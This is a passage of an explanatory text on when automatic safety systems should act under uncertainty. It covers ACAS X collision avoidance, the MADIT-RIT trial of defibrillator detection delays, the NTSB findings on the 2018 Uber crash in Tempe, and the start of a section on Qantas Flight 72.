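Uncertainty about the present position can also delay an alert. Suppose the sensors show that our aircraft is one step from the other, but not whether it is above or below. With four units left, knowing either position would justify an alert. If both are equally likely, however, climbing has an expected loss of 2.58, while the expected loss from waiting is still 1.75. The computer should order a climb only if it is at least 92% sure that our aircraft is above, whereas a system that acted on the most likely position would alert at 51%.

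This method can overestimate the benefit of waiting because its table gives the cost of each exact state, as if the computer would know that state from the next moment on. It accounts for uncertainty about how the aircraft may move, but not for the possibility that sensor readings stay unclear.

ACAS X reverses an advisory when the expected reduction in collision risk outweighs the penalty for reversing, so it doesn't need a fixed 100-foot condition. As with the two thresholds in the section on hysteresis, this penalty can make it right to continue a descent in a position where a climb would be right in a new encounter.

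### Simulated results

Kochenderfer and colleagues tested ACAS X on four kinds of encounter. The first came from radar tracks of more than 100,000 US encounters that had triggered TCAS alerts. The others were random encounters generated from a statistical model of US airspace, simulations of specific procedures such as parallel landings, and stress tests using unlikely but difficult encounters.

The risk ratio fell 46%, from 8.96% with TCAS to 4.80% with ACAS X. The overall alert rate fell 40%, but the change varied with the kind of encounter.

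| Kind of encounter | TCAS advisories | ACAS X advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionally 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Intentionally 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

In one encounter, TCAS ordered the crew to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, then reversed to a climb, then weakened the order. ACAS X issued only a "do not descend" instruction, which probably matched what the crew already intended.

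The replayed encounters include only cases in which TCAS alerted, so a comparison of alert rates on them misses any case in which only ACAS X would alert. The generated encounters are needed to find those cases.

### Limits of an optimised table

The policy is optimal only for the costs the designers chose. In the worked example, raising the cost of a collision from 100 to 1,000 makes the first alerts come two time units earlier. For ACAS X, experts reviewed the simulated results, adjusted the logic and reran the tests over six rounds. Engineers therefore still use judgment, but they apply it to the costs and the model instead of the individual rules.

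The model can also be incomplete. ACAS X issued more advisories on parallel approaches because its designers had not explicitly modelled such approaches. A simplified version that assumed pilots take exactly five seconds to respond gave no alert in the last five seconds, although a faster pilot might still have avoided a collision. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that safety can suffer when pilots deviate from such a fixed assumption, and they use a range of possible responses instead.

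The table is also hard to verify. Manufacturers can install a new one without changing the software, but an engineer can't check millions of entries by reading them. Simulations can expose bad advice only in the encounters they include, and they may not include some rare combinations of positions and speeds. A proof of safety would have to cover every entry, the positions between entries, and pilots who don't respond as expected.

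ACAS X has since become a family of systems. *ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, lists versions for airliners, large and small drones, and helicopters. The standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published a technical standard for the airliner version in 2018, but as of 2026 most airliners still use TCAS II. The two systems therefore have to work together, and they use the same coordination messages.

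## Implanted defibrillators: a randomised trial of waiting longer

The designers of ACAS X tested their waiting rules on simulated encounters. To test waiting rules for implanted defibrillators, cardiologists have randomly assigned patients to devices that wait a shorter or longer time before acting.

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a device for people at risk of sudden cardiac death. A wire from the device into the heart picks up the electrical signal of each beat and can deliver a shock. The device mainly targets *ventricular fibrillation* (VF), in which the heart's lower chambers quiver and stop pumping blood. The patient collapses within seconds and, without a shock, usually dies within minutes. *Ventricular tachycardia* (VT) is a fast but more organised rhythm in the same chambers. It can turn into VF, but it can also end by itself.

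An unnecessary shock is painful, and the patient is often fully awake when it happens. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* reviews how shocks can also injure the heart muscle. But if a needed shock comes too late, the patient can die.

### How the device counts beats

The device measures the interval between each beat and the next, and classifies it by length. An interval of 300 milliseconds corresponds to 200 beats per minute (bpm). The device might detect VF only when 30 of the last 40 intervals are shorter than 300 milliseconds. At 240 bpm, 30 beats take 7.5 seconds. Charging for the shock takes several more seconds. Many devices use that time for *antitachycardia pacing*, a burst of small electrical pulses that can end VT painlessly. Pacing is a graded action, and the device delivers the shock if pacing fails.

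Doctors can make the device wait for more evidence by raising the rate threshold, which excludes slower rhythms, or by lengthening the delay, which gives every rhythm more time to end.

Fast rhythms can also start in the upper chambers, for example during exercise, and these seldom need a shock. The device checks features such as regularity to distinguish them from VT. Treating such a rhythm, or electrical noise, is called *inappropriate*. Treating a real VT counts as appropriate even if the VT would have ended on its own a few seconds later.

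Doctors used to program ICDs to act quickly. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, they believed that preventing sudden death required short detection times and low thresholds.

### The MADIT-RIT trial

Moss, Schuger and colleagues (2012) tested this belief in *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three groups and followed them for 1.4 years on average. The patients were at high risk but had not yet had a life-threatening ventricular arrhythmia. The table shows how long a fast rhythm had to last before the device began treatment.

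| Group | 170–199 bpm | 200–249 bpm | 250 bpm or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (514 patients) | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate (500 patients) | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed (486 patients) | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The hazard ratios below compare a group's risk at any given time with the conventional group's risk. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

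| Outcome | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Hazard ratio for first inappropriate treatment | – | 0.21 (0.13–0.34) | 0.24 (0.15–0.40) |
| Patients with appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Deaths | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |
| Hazard ratio for death | – | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |

Both new settings cut inappropriate treatment by more than three quarters. The evidence that they reduced deaths is weaker. The interval for the high-rate setting runs from a 15% to a 76% reduction in risk, and the interval for the delayed setting just includes no reduction.

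### Separating the threshold from the delay

Unlike the conventional group's devices, the high-rate group's did not treat rhythms below 200 bpm, and they waited 1.5 seconds longer before treating faster ones. The delayed group is closer to a test of delay alone, because its devices treated the same heart rates as the conventional ones, only later. But they also used a different method of telling VT from rhythms that start in the upper chambers.

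Another randomised trial, ADVANCE III, compared a counter that required 18 of 24 fast intervals with one that required 30 of 40. At 240 bpm, the longer count means waiting 7.5 seconds instead of 4.5. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that the longer count led to fewer inappropriate shocks without more fainting. The ENHANCED-ICD study required 60 of 80 intervals, or 15 seconds at the same rate. *Reducing Unnecessary Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Therapy With ENHANCED Programming* reports that this was safe over a median follow-up of 1.3 years.

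*Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks* re-examined shocks from the OPTION trial to compare rate thresholds of 170 and 200 bpm. Among patients whose devices sensed only the lower chambers, significantly fewer had inappropriate shocks at the 200 bpm threshold. Among patients whose devices also sensed an upper chamber, the threshold made no difference. A second source of evidence may therefore reduce the need for a high threshold, although the researchers reclassified past shocks and did not reprogram any devices.

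*The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 bpm. The rate of inappropriate treatment was 2% a year, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the programming, but the registry had no comparison group.

### Why waiting helped

In MADIT-RIT, the share of patients with appropriate treatment fell from 22% in the conventional group to 6% in the delayed group. Random assignment probably gave the groups similar numbers of arrhythmias, so about three quarters of the patients who would have had appropriate treatment under conventional settings seem to have avoided it because their arrhythmias ended during the delay. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) also concludes that many slower VTs end on their own. *Wearing Protection or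 Wearing Assumptions?* points out that a device that ends an arrhythmia has not necessarily prevented a death.

Treatment also carries risks, even in its mild form, pacing. The American College of Cardiology notes that pacing, as well as shocks, may have harmed patients in the trial. *Sudden unexpected death in patients with implanted cardiac defibrillators* (Goldstein, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) analyses device data from 24 patients who died suddenly in an earlier trial, MADIT-CRT. In two of them, the device had set off the fatal rhythm.

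Researchers still don't know exactly why fewer patients died. *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* described the cause as incompletely evaluated and looked for factors linked to the deaths. MDedge's *Underlying heart rhythm, not ICD shocks, drives mortality* reports the competing view that sustained arrhythmias are a sign of a sicker heart. That could explain why patients who receive shocks die more often than those who don't, but not why deaths differed between randomly assigned groups, which should be equally sick on average. With only 71 deaths in the trial, chance may explain part of the difference.

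### When counters lose the evidence

Stuart's *AHA*, a news report on the trial, quotes an editorial by the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff, who advised "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". Wilkoff accepted that devices would then systematically miss some important arrhythmias.

*Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) described ten patients whose implanted defibrillators worked normally but did not treat ventricular fibrillation in time. Five died, four needed shocks from an external defibrillator, and one survived after a delayed shock from the implanted defibrillator.

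In one case, a 66-year-old man's ICD detected VF and began charging. VF's electrical signals vary in size, and the device missed several small ones, so the gaps between those it picked up looked like slow beats. It was programmed to end an episode after five slow intervals in a row, not counting any it couldn't classify. Intervals longer than 315 milliseconds (190 bpm) counted as slow, and the fifth lasted 332 (181 bpm). Nine seconds after detecting VF, and less than a second after it finished charging, the device classified the rhythm as normal, cancelled the shock and reset its counters. It never detected the VF again. Paramedics restarted the man's heart, but he died of brain damage.

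When the device started charging, it committed to a shock that it could still cancel if the heart recovered, but missed signals could also meet the condition for cancelling. A trial had tested a threshold of 180 bpm in that maker's devices. At that threshold, the fifth interval would not have counted as slow, and the device would have delivered the shock.

One patient who died, an 87-year-old man, had a device with a counter that needed 32 fast intervals in a row. Occasional slow readings kept resetting it to zero, like the counter in the section on Wald's test. Suppose a device reads one interval in ten as slow during VF at 240 bpm. A rule that requires 30 of the last 40 intervals to be fast detects the VF after about 33 intervals, or 8 seconds. A rule that requires 32 in a row takes 281 intervals on average, or 70 seconds. The man's device also had counters of the 30-of-40 kind, but they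 required faster beats, and his VF never satisfied them.

Other safeguards against false alarms also failed:

- A device used pacing on a VT, which slowed to between 180 and 189 bpm. The threshold was 200, so the device ended the episode, although the VT had not stopped. About a minute later it detected VF, and missed signals then made it cancel several shocks. This patient survived.
- A device missed some beats during VF and measured the rate as 217 bpm. At that rate it also checked for regularity, and because VF is irregular, it classified the rhythm as one from the upper chambers and withheld treatment. The patient died.
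- A device mistook heart signals for a faulty wire and raised its requirement from 18 of 24 intervals to 30 of 40 during a cardiac arrest. Hospital staff had to shock the patient externally.

Long delays make such faults worse because missed beats are more likely to interrupt a longer count. But the high rate thresholds were at least as important. Seven of the ten patients had thresholds that general guidelines allowed but no published trial had tested in that maker's devices. Thøgersen and colleagues concluded that a tested threshold would have led to prompt shocks in at least four of the ten.

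### What failure reports leave out

Two of the hospitals tracked all deaths among their ICD patients. Untreated VF accounted for 5 of the 47 deaths, including 5 of the 9 sudden ones. The failures therefore matter, but we can't tell from these figures whether quicker settings would have saved more patients overall.

Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2019) explain in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* why such reports are one-sided. Doctors record each failure to treat in detail, but patients who avoid an unnecessary shock never find out. In MADIT-RIT, the high-rate group had about 16 fewer patients with inappropriate treatment and three fewer deaths per 100 patients than the conventional group. Nobody can tell which patients benefited, so case reports cannot describe them, and the benefit appears only when groups are compared.

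Trials can miss rare failures, though. Thøgersen and colleagues found no reported deaths from untreated arrhythmias among 6,414 trial patients whose devices had longer delays or higher thresholds. If investigators had recognised every such death, the true rate would very probably be below 1 in 2,100. But doctors rarely examine an ICD after the patient dies. Goldstein and colleagues studied 24 sudden deaths and found that a third resulted from arrhythmias that the device missed or could not stop. In another 54%, the device had recorded no dangerous fast rhythm, either because there was none or because the device missed it.

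*When ICDs Do Not Deliver* (Monkhouse, Swerdlow, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) describes how reassuring data can mislead. A review of 849 patients at Barts Heart Centre in London found no undetected arrhythmias over an average of 20 months. The centre kept similar settings for its more than 4,000 ICD patients, and later found six who had died without appropriate shocks. At a rate of six in 4,000, a group of 849 would have a 28% chance of containing no such cases. The centre discovered the six only through incidental downloads from their devices, so there may have been more.

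### Current guidance

As of 2026, the main international guidance is still the 2015 consensus statement with its 2019 update. In the update, Stiles and colleagues recommend settings for each maker's devices for patients who have never had VT. Medtronic devices should require 30 of 40 intervals at 188 bpm or more before treating. Boston Scientific devices, the make used in MADIT-RIT, should wait 12 seconds at rates from 185 bpm and 5 seconds at rates from 250 bpm, or treat only rhythms of at least 200 bpm, after 2.5 seconds.

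The update warns that stray slow beats can reset the counters in Abbott devices, formerly sold as St. Jude Medical, and suggests shorter counts for patients whose signals are hard to sense. Its threshold for these devices is 187 bpm, or one beat every 321 milliseconds, so the 332-millisecond interval that cancelled the 66-year-old man's shock would still have counted as slow.

Monkhouse and colleagues want doctors to prioritise detecting arrhythmias in high-risk patients, and to examine every ICD after death, preferably within 24 to 48 hours.

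Many doctors have not adopted the longer waits. Perrotta, Calò and colleagues studied 4,021 Italian patients with Boston Scientific devices in *Adherence to consensus-based implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming and impact on therapy delivery* (2026). Only 0.3% of devices met all the high-rate criteria before the company changed its default settings in 2020, compared with 15% in 2023. Doctors rarely changed the settings later. Patients with high-rate settings had about half the risk of receiving pacing or a shock, but the study could not show which treatments were necessary.

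### Where the result applies

Let T be the harm from treatment, q the probability that the arrhythmia ends by itself during the delay, and D the extra harm from treating it late if it doesn't. Treating at once has an expected harm of T, and waiting has an expected harm of (1 − q) × (T + D). Waiting is therefore better when

D < T × q / (1 − q).

If three quarters of arrhythmias end during the delay, waiting is better when the extra harm from late treatment is less than three times the harm from treatment itself. If only 1% end in that time, the extra harm must be less than about 1% of the harm from treatment. VF seldom ends by itself and becomes more dangerous with every second, so even the delayed group's devices waited only 2.5 seconds at heart rates of 250 bpm or more.

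MADIT-RIT provides rare randomised evidence on how long an automatic device should wait, but it supports long delays only for alarms that often resolve on their own. A designer would have to measure how often hazards clear the road without any braking, and how much more harm braking late causes when they don't clear, before applying the trial's result to a car's brakes.

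## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018: lost tracking history and one second without braking

Uber programmed its self-driving test cars to withhold braking for one second after detecting an emergency. The delay, like the longer ones in defibrillators, was meant to avoid acting on false alarms. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Business Insider calls hers the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle.

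Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own sensors and driving software. The system was still in development, so an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres per second), the speed limit, in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, where there was no crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by street lights, and nothing blocked the line of sight between her and the car.

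### What the software recorded

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from Uber's data. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What happened |
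|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | Radar detects her and estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Lidar detects her; the software treats her as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | The label changes; no tracking history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | The label stays the same, so the software uses her recent positions |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | Each change of label discards the history |
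| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | The label changes; no tracking history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | The label stays the same |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering around her is no longer possible; the second without braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's lane, fully in its path | The second ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
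| 0.02 | – | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | – | – | The car hits her at 39 mph |

The sensors reported no faults. Radar detected Herzberg when she was about 107 metres away. Every later label came from the lidar, which measures distances with laser light. None of the labels was "pedestrian". The car slowed from 45 mph to 43 mph before the software detected an emergency, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

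Some accounts of the crash give slightly different figures. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published two months after the crash, said that the software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed, and defined emergency braking as deceleration above 6.5 metres per second squared. The final report gives 1.2 seconds and 7 metres per second squared.

### How a changed label erased her movement

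The software predicted an object's path from its *goal* and its *tracking history*, the list of places where the software had previously detected it. The goal depended on the object's label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was and counted it as an obstacle only if it was already in the car's path.

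When the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history to predict its path. Herzberg's label changed so often that the software seldom had more than a few tenths of a second of movement to predict from. It switched between predicting that she would stay still in the left lane and that she would travel along it, neither of which would have brought her into the car's path.

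The NTSB's measurements allow a rough estimate of her walking speed. She was about 3 metres into the road when radar detected her. After 1.7 seconds, at 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left through lane, which begins about 6 metres in, judging by the lane widths. Her speed was therefore nearly 1.8 metres per second. At that pace she would cross the 4.1-metre lane in 2.3 seconds and step into the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact. The software first recorded her as partly in that lane 1.5 seconds before impact.

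A forecast that extended her past movement in a straight line would thus have been accurate, whatever label the system gave her, but it needed a long enough history. Suppose each measurement of her position was typically off by 20 centimetres. Two measurements 0.3 seconds apart would give her sideways speed with a typical error of 0.9 metres per second, about half her actual sideways speed. With 1.7 seconds between them, the error would be under 0.2 metres per second.

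CUSUM also resets, but only when the evidence collected so far favours "no change", whereas Uber's software discarded evidence that someone was approaching the car's lane. Tracking can also fail without a change of label. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes a Cruise robotaxi that stopped tracking a pedestrian two seconds before hitting her.

Keeping the history might not have been enough by itself. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had a short history and still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. Classifying her correctly as a pedestrian would not have given her the goal of crossing either, because the software assigned pedestrians no explicit goal away from crosswalks. It could predict a crossing there only from their measured speed, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

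Uber had reason to expect people to cross there. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber also trained its operators for this.

In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Driscoll (2019) questioned the emphasis on classification. Driscoll thought it was enough for now to separate objects that are dangerous to hit from harmless ones such as blowing snow or plastic bags. Peter Ladkin, to whom Driscoll was replying, pointed out that if the software restarts an object's trajectory at every new label, it can't use the simple safeguard of braking for anything on a collision course, identified or not.

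Driscoll's two classes would have been enough in Tempe, where the object was already moving towards the car's lane. Software that also uses labels to forecast motion can still keep an object's history when its label changes.

*Fast or Accurate?* (2022) interprets the crash as a badly managed trade-off between speed and accuracy, in which conflicting sensor data about whether a pedestrian was there wasn't resolved in time for the car to brake safely. That explains only part of what happened. The conflicting labels after the first one all came from the lidar, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. More time would have helped little, because the system discarded her tracking history whenever the label changed.

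When the software last labeled Herzberg "other", she was partly in the car's lane. The software treated objects with that label as stationary, so it planned to pass her on the right. But she was walking to the right, and within 0.3 seconds she had moved far enough to make that plan impossible.

### The rules for emergencies

Uber's software limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and *jerk*, the rate at which deceleration builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed. Within these limits, it took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. An *emergency* was any situation in which preventing a collision would require exceeding either limit.

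When the software detected an emergency, it began what Uber called *action suppression*. For one second it withheld braking while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that time. If the operator didn't and the danger remained, the software had two options:

- If braking within the limits could now prevent the collision, it braked as hard as they allowed.
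- If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard merely to make the collision less severe.

In Tempe, the software followed the second rule. Suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. When it ended, the software still could not avoid the collision within the limits, so it sounded the alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It is unclear whether the slowdown started before the operator took the wheel.

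The two rules made hard braking after suppression unlikely. By definition, suppression started only when braking within the limits could no longer prevent a collision. If the obstacle is real and stationary, a car travelling at 20 metres per second is almost 20 metres closer to it one second later, and braking within the limits is even less able to prevent the crash. The first option was therefore useful mainly when the danger had eased, for example because the obstacle had moved partly out of the way.

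The software did not warn the operator when suppression began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the software alerted the operator at that point and handed over control, but according to the final NTSB report, it gave no alert until the second was over. During that second, Uber was relying on the operator to notice a hazard the software had already detected.

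### When the car had to start braking

The figures below are an idealised calculation and do not come from the NTSB. They assume a car travelling at a steady 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, with no delay in the brakes. Dividing the stopping distance by that speed gives the latest time the car can start braking and still stop, measured in seconds before it would otherwise hit the obstacle.

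| Braking rule | Distance to stop | Last useful moment |
|---|---|---|
| 9 metres per second squared at once, the most the road allowed | 22 metres | 1.1 seconds before impact |
| 7 metres per second squared at once | 29 metres | 1.4 seconds |
| 7 metres per second squared with Uber's jerk limit of 5 | 42 metres | 2.1 seconds |
| The same, after one second without braking | 62 metres | 3.1 seconds |

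In the third row, the car travels 25.7 metres during the 1.4 seconds it takes braking to build up, and slows to 15.1 metres per second. It then needs another 16.3 metres to stop. The jerk limit therefore leaves 0.7 seconds less for deciding.

The fourth row shows how early the software would have to recognise a hazard if the one-second wait applied to every stop. Under Uber's rules, a hazard 62 metres away wouldn't trigger the wait, because braking within the limits would be enough. The software's actual deadline was therefore about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that moment the software had labelled Herzberg a bicycle travelling along the next lane, and it recognised the emergency 0.9 seconds later.

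The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. If the software had extended her path in a straight line at that moment, the car could have stopped in time with an average deceleration of 2.7 metres per second squared. That is well within Uber's limits, so suppression would never have started. Because the software lost her tracking history and assigned her the wrong goals, an ordinary stop became an emergency for which it had no effective response.

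A graded action, such as gentle early braking, could have made up for some of the uncertainty. Suppose the software had begun slowing the car at 2 metres per second squared when the label started switching, 3.8 seconds before the actual impact. When Herzberg was partly in the car's lane 2.3 seconds later, the car would have been about 30 metres from her, travelling at 15.8 metres per second. It could then have stopped in 23 metres without exceeding the old limits on braking and jerk. The software would not have needed to identify her or predict her path before she entered the lane.

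But labels flip often in ordinary driving, so slowing for every unstable label would be a poor general rule. A better trigger would combine doubt about what an object is with evidence that it is moving towards the car's lane.

### What braking could still have done at 1.2 seconds

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when suppression began, and was already slowing slightly for the turn. Braking at the limit of the road's grip would have stopped it in about 21 metres, so in theory it could have stopped just short of her. But brakes need a moment to build up force, so the car would probably still have hit her, at a much lower speed.

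Uber's limits on braking would have reduced the benefit of braking sooner. If the software had started braking immediately and kept to its jerk limit of 5, the car would have hit her at about 30 mph instead of 39. With a jerk limit of 20, which Uber adopted after the crash, the car would have hit her at about 22 mph, with about a third of the energy it actually had.

When suppression ended, the car was less than 4 metres away. Hard braking from there would have made almost no difference, so the rule against braking merely to lessen a crash did little further harm. Uber needed to change both that rule and the suppression. Removing suppression alone would not have helped, because the collision was already unavoidable within the limits 1.2 seconds before impact, and the rule would still have prevented hard braking.

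The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the software took control of the car. According to Uber and Volvo, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals. The brakes also had no mechanism for prioritizing commands if both systems sent them.

Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's path and walking speed. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results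 on a track, where a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### Why Uber withheld braking

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, gives Uber's explanation. Engineers worried that the unfinished software would detect hazards that weren't there and make the car perform extreme manoeuvres.

Business Insider obtained an internal email from November 2017 in which several engineers announced they were turning off emergency actions such as hard braking and sharp swerves. They argued that these could be dangerous if the operator didn't take over in time and other drivers weren't paying attention, so "it is better to suppress plans with emergency actions". Current and former employees told Business Insider that the software sometimes misclassified shadows of tree branches as obstacles, and the car might stop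 for them. An Uber spokesperson denied this and said the cars stopped only for actual branches in the road.

Ladkin also saw a technical case for limiting such braking, because a car that brakes hard where a human wouldn't is likely to be hit from behind. Uber's crash record offers some support for this concern. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those 25 followed a sudden stop.

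Comfort may have been another motive. Business Insider reported that two days before the engineers' email, a product document included a request for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a demonstration planned for the end of the year. Some employees said managers wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive with a smooth ride. The email gives only safety reasons, so it doesn't show whether the document influenced the decision.

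The formula from the section on defibrillators can test Uber's argument. Suppose an unnecessary hard stop does 1 unit of harm, and a one-second delay lets an avoidable collision happen, which does 99 units. Waiting is worthwhile only if more than 99% of detected emergencies disappear within that second. If an attentive operator would prevent nine in ten of these collisions, the expected harm from the delay falls to 9.9 units, and waiting is worthwhile if more than about 91% disappear.

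The case for waiting therefore depended heavily on the operator. Uber's operator looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. If operators miss 34% of real hazards as a result and catch all the others, more than 97% of emergencies would have to disappear for waiting to be justified. Uber cited concern about false alarms, but the NTSB reports no measured rate that would show whether suppression met any of these figures.

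The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action, as Uber's one-second pause did, may be technically reasonable in a system still under development, where errors are expected. It objected to Uber combining the pause with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, after also switching off Volvo's system. Together these choices removed layers of protection and left the operator as the main safeguard.

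### The operator and the probable cause

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In the last three minutes before impact, she looked down 23 times towards the console, where she had put the phone. The last glance began about six seconds before impact and ended about one second before it, and she didn't brake until 0.7 seconds after the collision.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Four days later, at the same time of night, a police officer driving the car slowly towards the site could see a colleague dressed like Herzberg from 194 metres away. In the crash itself, the car was travelling at normal speed and came out of a bend about 3.9 seconds before impact. Herzberg was then entering the left through lane and would have been in a driver's normal field of view.

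According to the NTSB, a driver who braked as hard as possible by about 2 seconds before impact would have stopped in time. This estimate appears to be cautious, because it uses the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop as the deadline for braking. A car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would have covered in the same time without braking, so full braking could have started as late as about 1.1 seconds before impact.

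Uber had made the operator's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record the software's mistakes. It then gave both tasks to a single operator, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the footage. The NTSB describes *automation complacency*, people's tendency to monitor a system less carefully the more reliably it works. This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

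The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed several contributing factors:

- Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about automation complacency. The NTSB attributed all of this to an inadequate safety culture.
- Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
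- Arizona's transport department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

The statement does not name the lost tracking history or action suppression, but the report's analysis discusses both. The report found that Uber failed to manage the risk from the software's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path, and that testing was more dangerous because the system did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) traces responsibility for the crash through these technical and human failures. It also notes that Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court and that prosecutors said in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable.

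### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, after changing several of the rules that had failed in Tempe.

| Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|
| A changed label removed the tracking history from path prediction | The software uses all of an object's earlier positions, whatever its label |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks had no explicit goal | Crossing the road is a possible goal anywhere |
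| Braking stopped for one second in an emergency | The software brakes without this delay |
| No hard braking for an unavoidable collision | The software brakes hard to lessen the impact |
| Jerk limit of 5 metres per second cubed | Jerk limit of 20 |
| Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Volvo's system stays on, and Uber's radars use a different frequency |
| One operator | Two operators, with a camera that detects when the one in the driver's seat looks away |

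In the idealised calculation, the new jerk limit alone moves the last useful moment from 2.1 seconds to 1.6 seconds. Uber removed suppression gradually. It first shortened the delay to less than a second while it tested the effect.

Uber then ran sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross in front of the car. It began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to avoid the collision with gentle braking.

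The result doesn't show which change mattered most, because the new software included other improvements and also classified her as a pedestrian, which the old version never did. The result also doesn't show how the software would have performed if its classification of her had kept changing, which would have been a better test of the new tracking rule.

Uber also told the NTSB that removing suppression had not led to more hard braking for false alarms. But by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Under the new limits, a car at that speed can stop in about 11 metres, compared with 32 metres at 45 mph. It can therefore get much closer to an object before it has to decide whether to brake, so fewer of the emergencies it detects should be false alarms. These tests don't show how often the same software would have braked for false alarms at the speed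 the car was driving in Tempe.

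## Qantas Flight 72, 2008: a filter that trusted a faulty sensor again after 1.2 seconds

Uber's software lost its record of a pedestrian's movement whenever her label changed. The flight control computers of an Airbus A330 lost their record of a sensor unit's errors. When the unit sent a false reading, they stopped using its data for 1.2 seconds and then used it as before.

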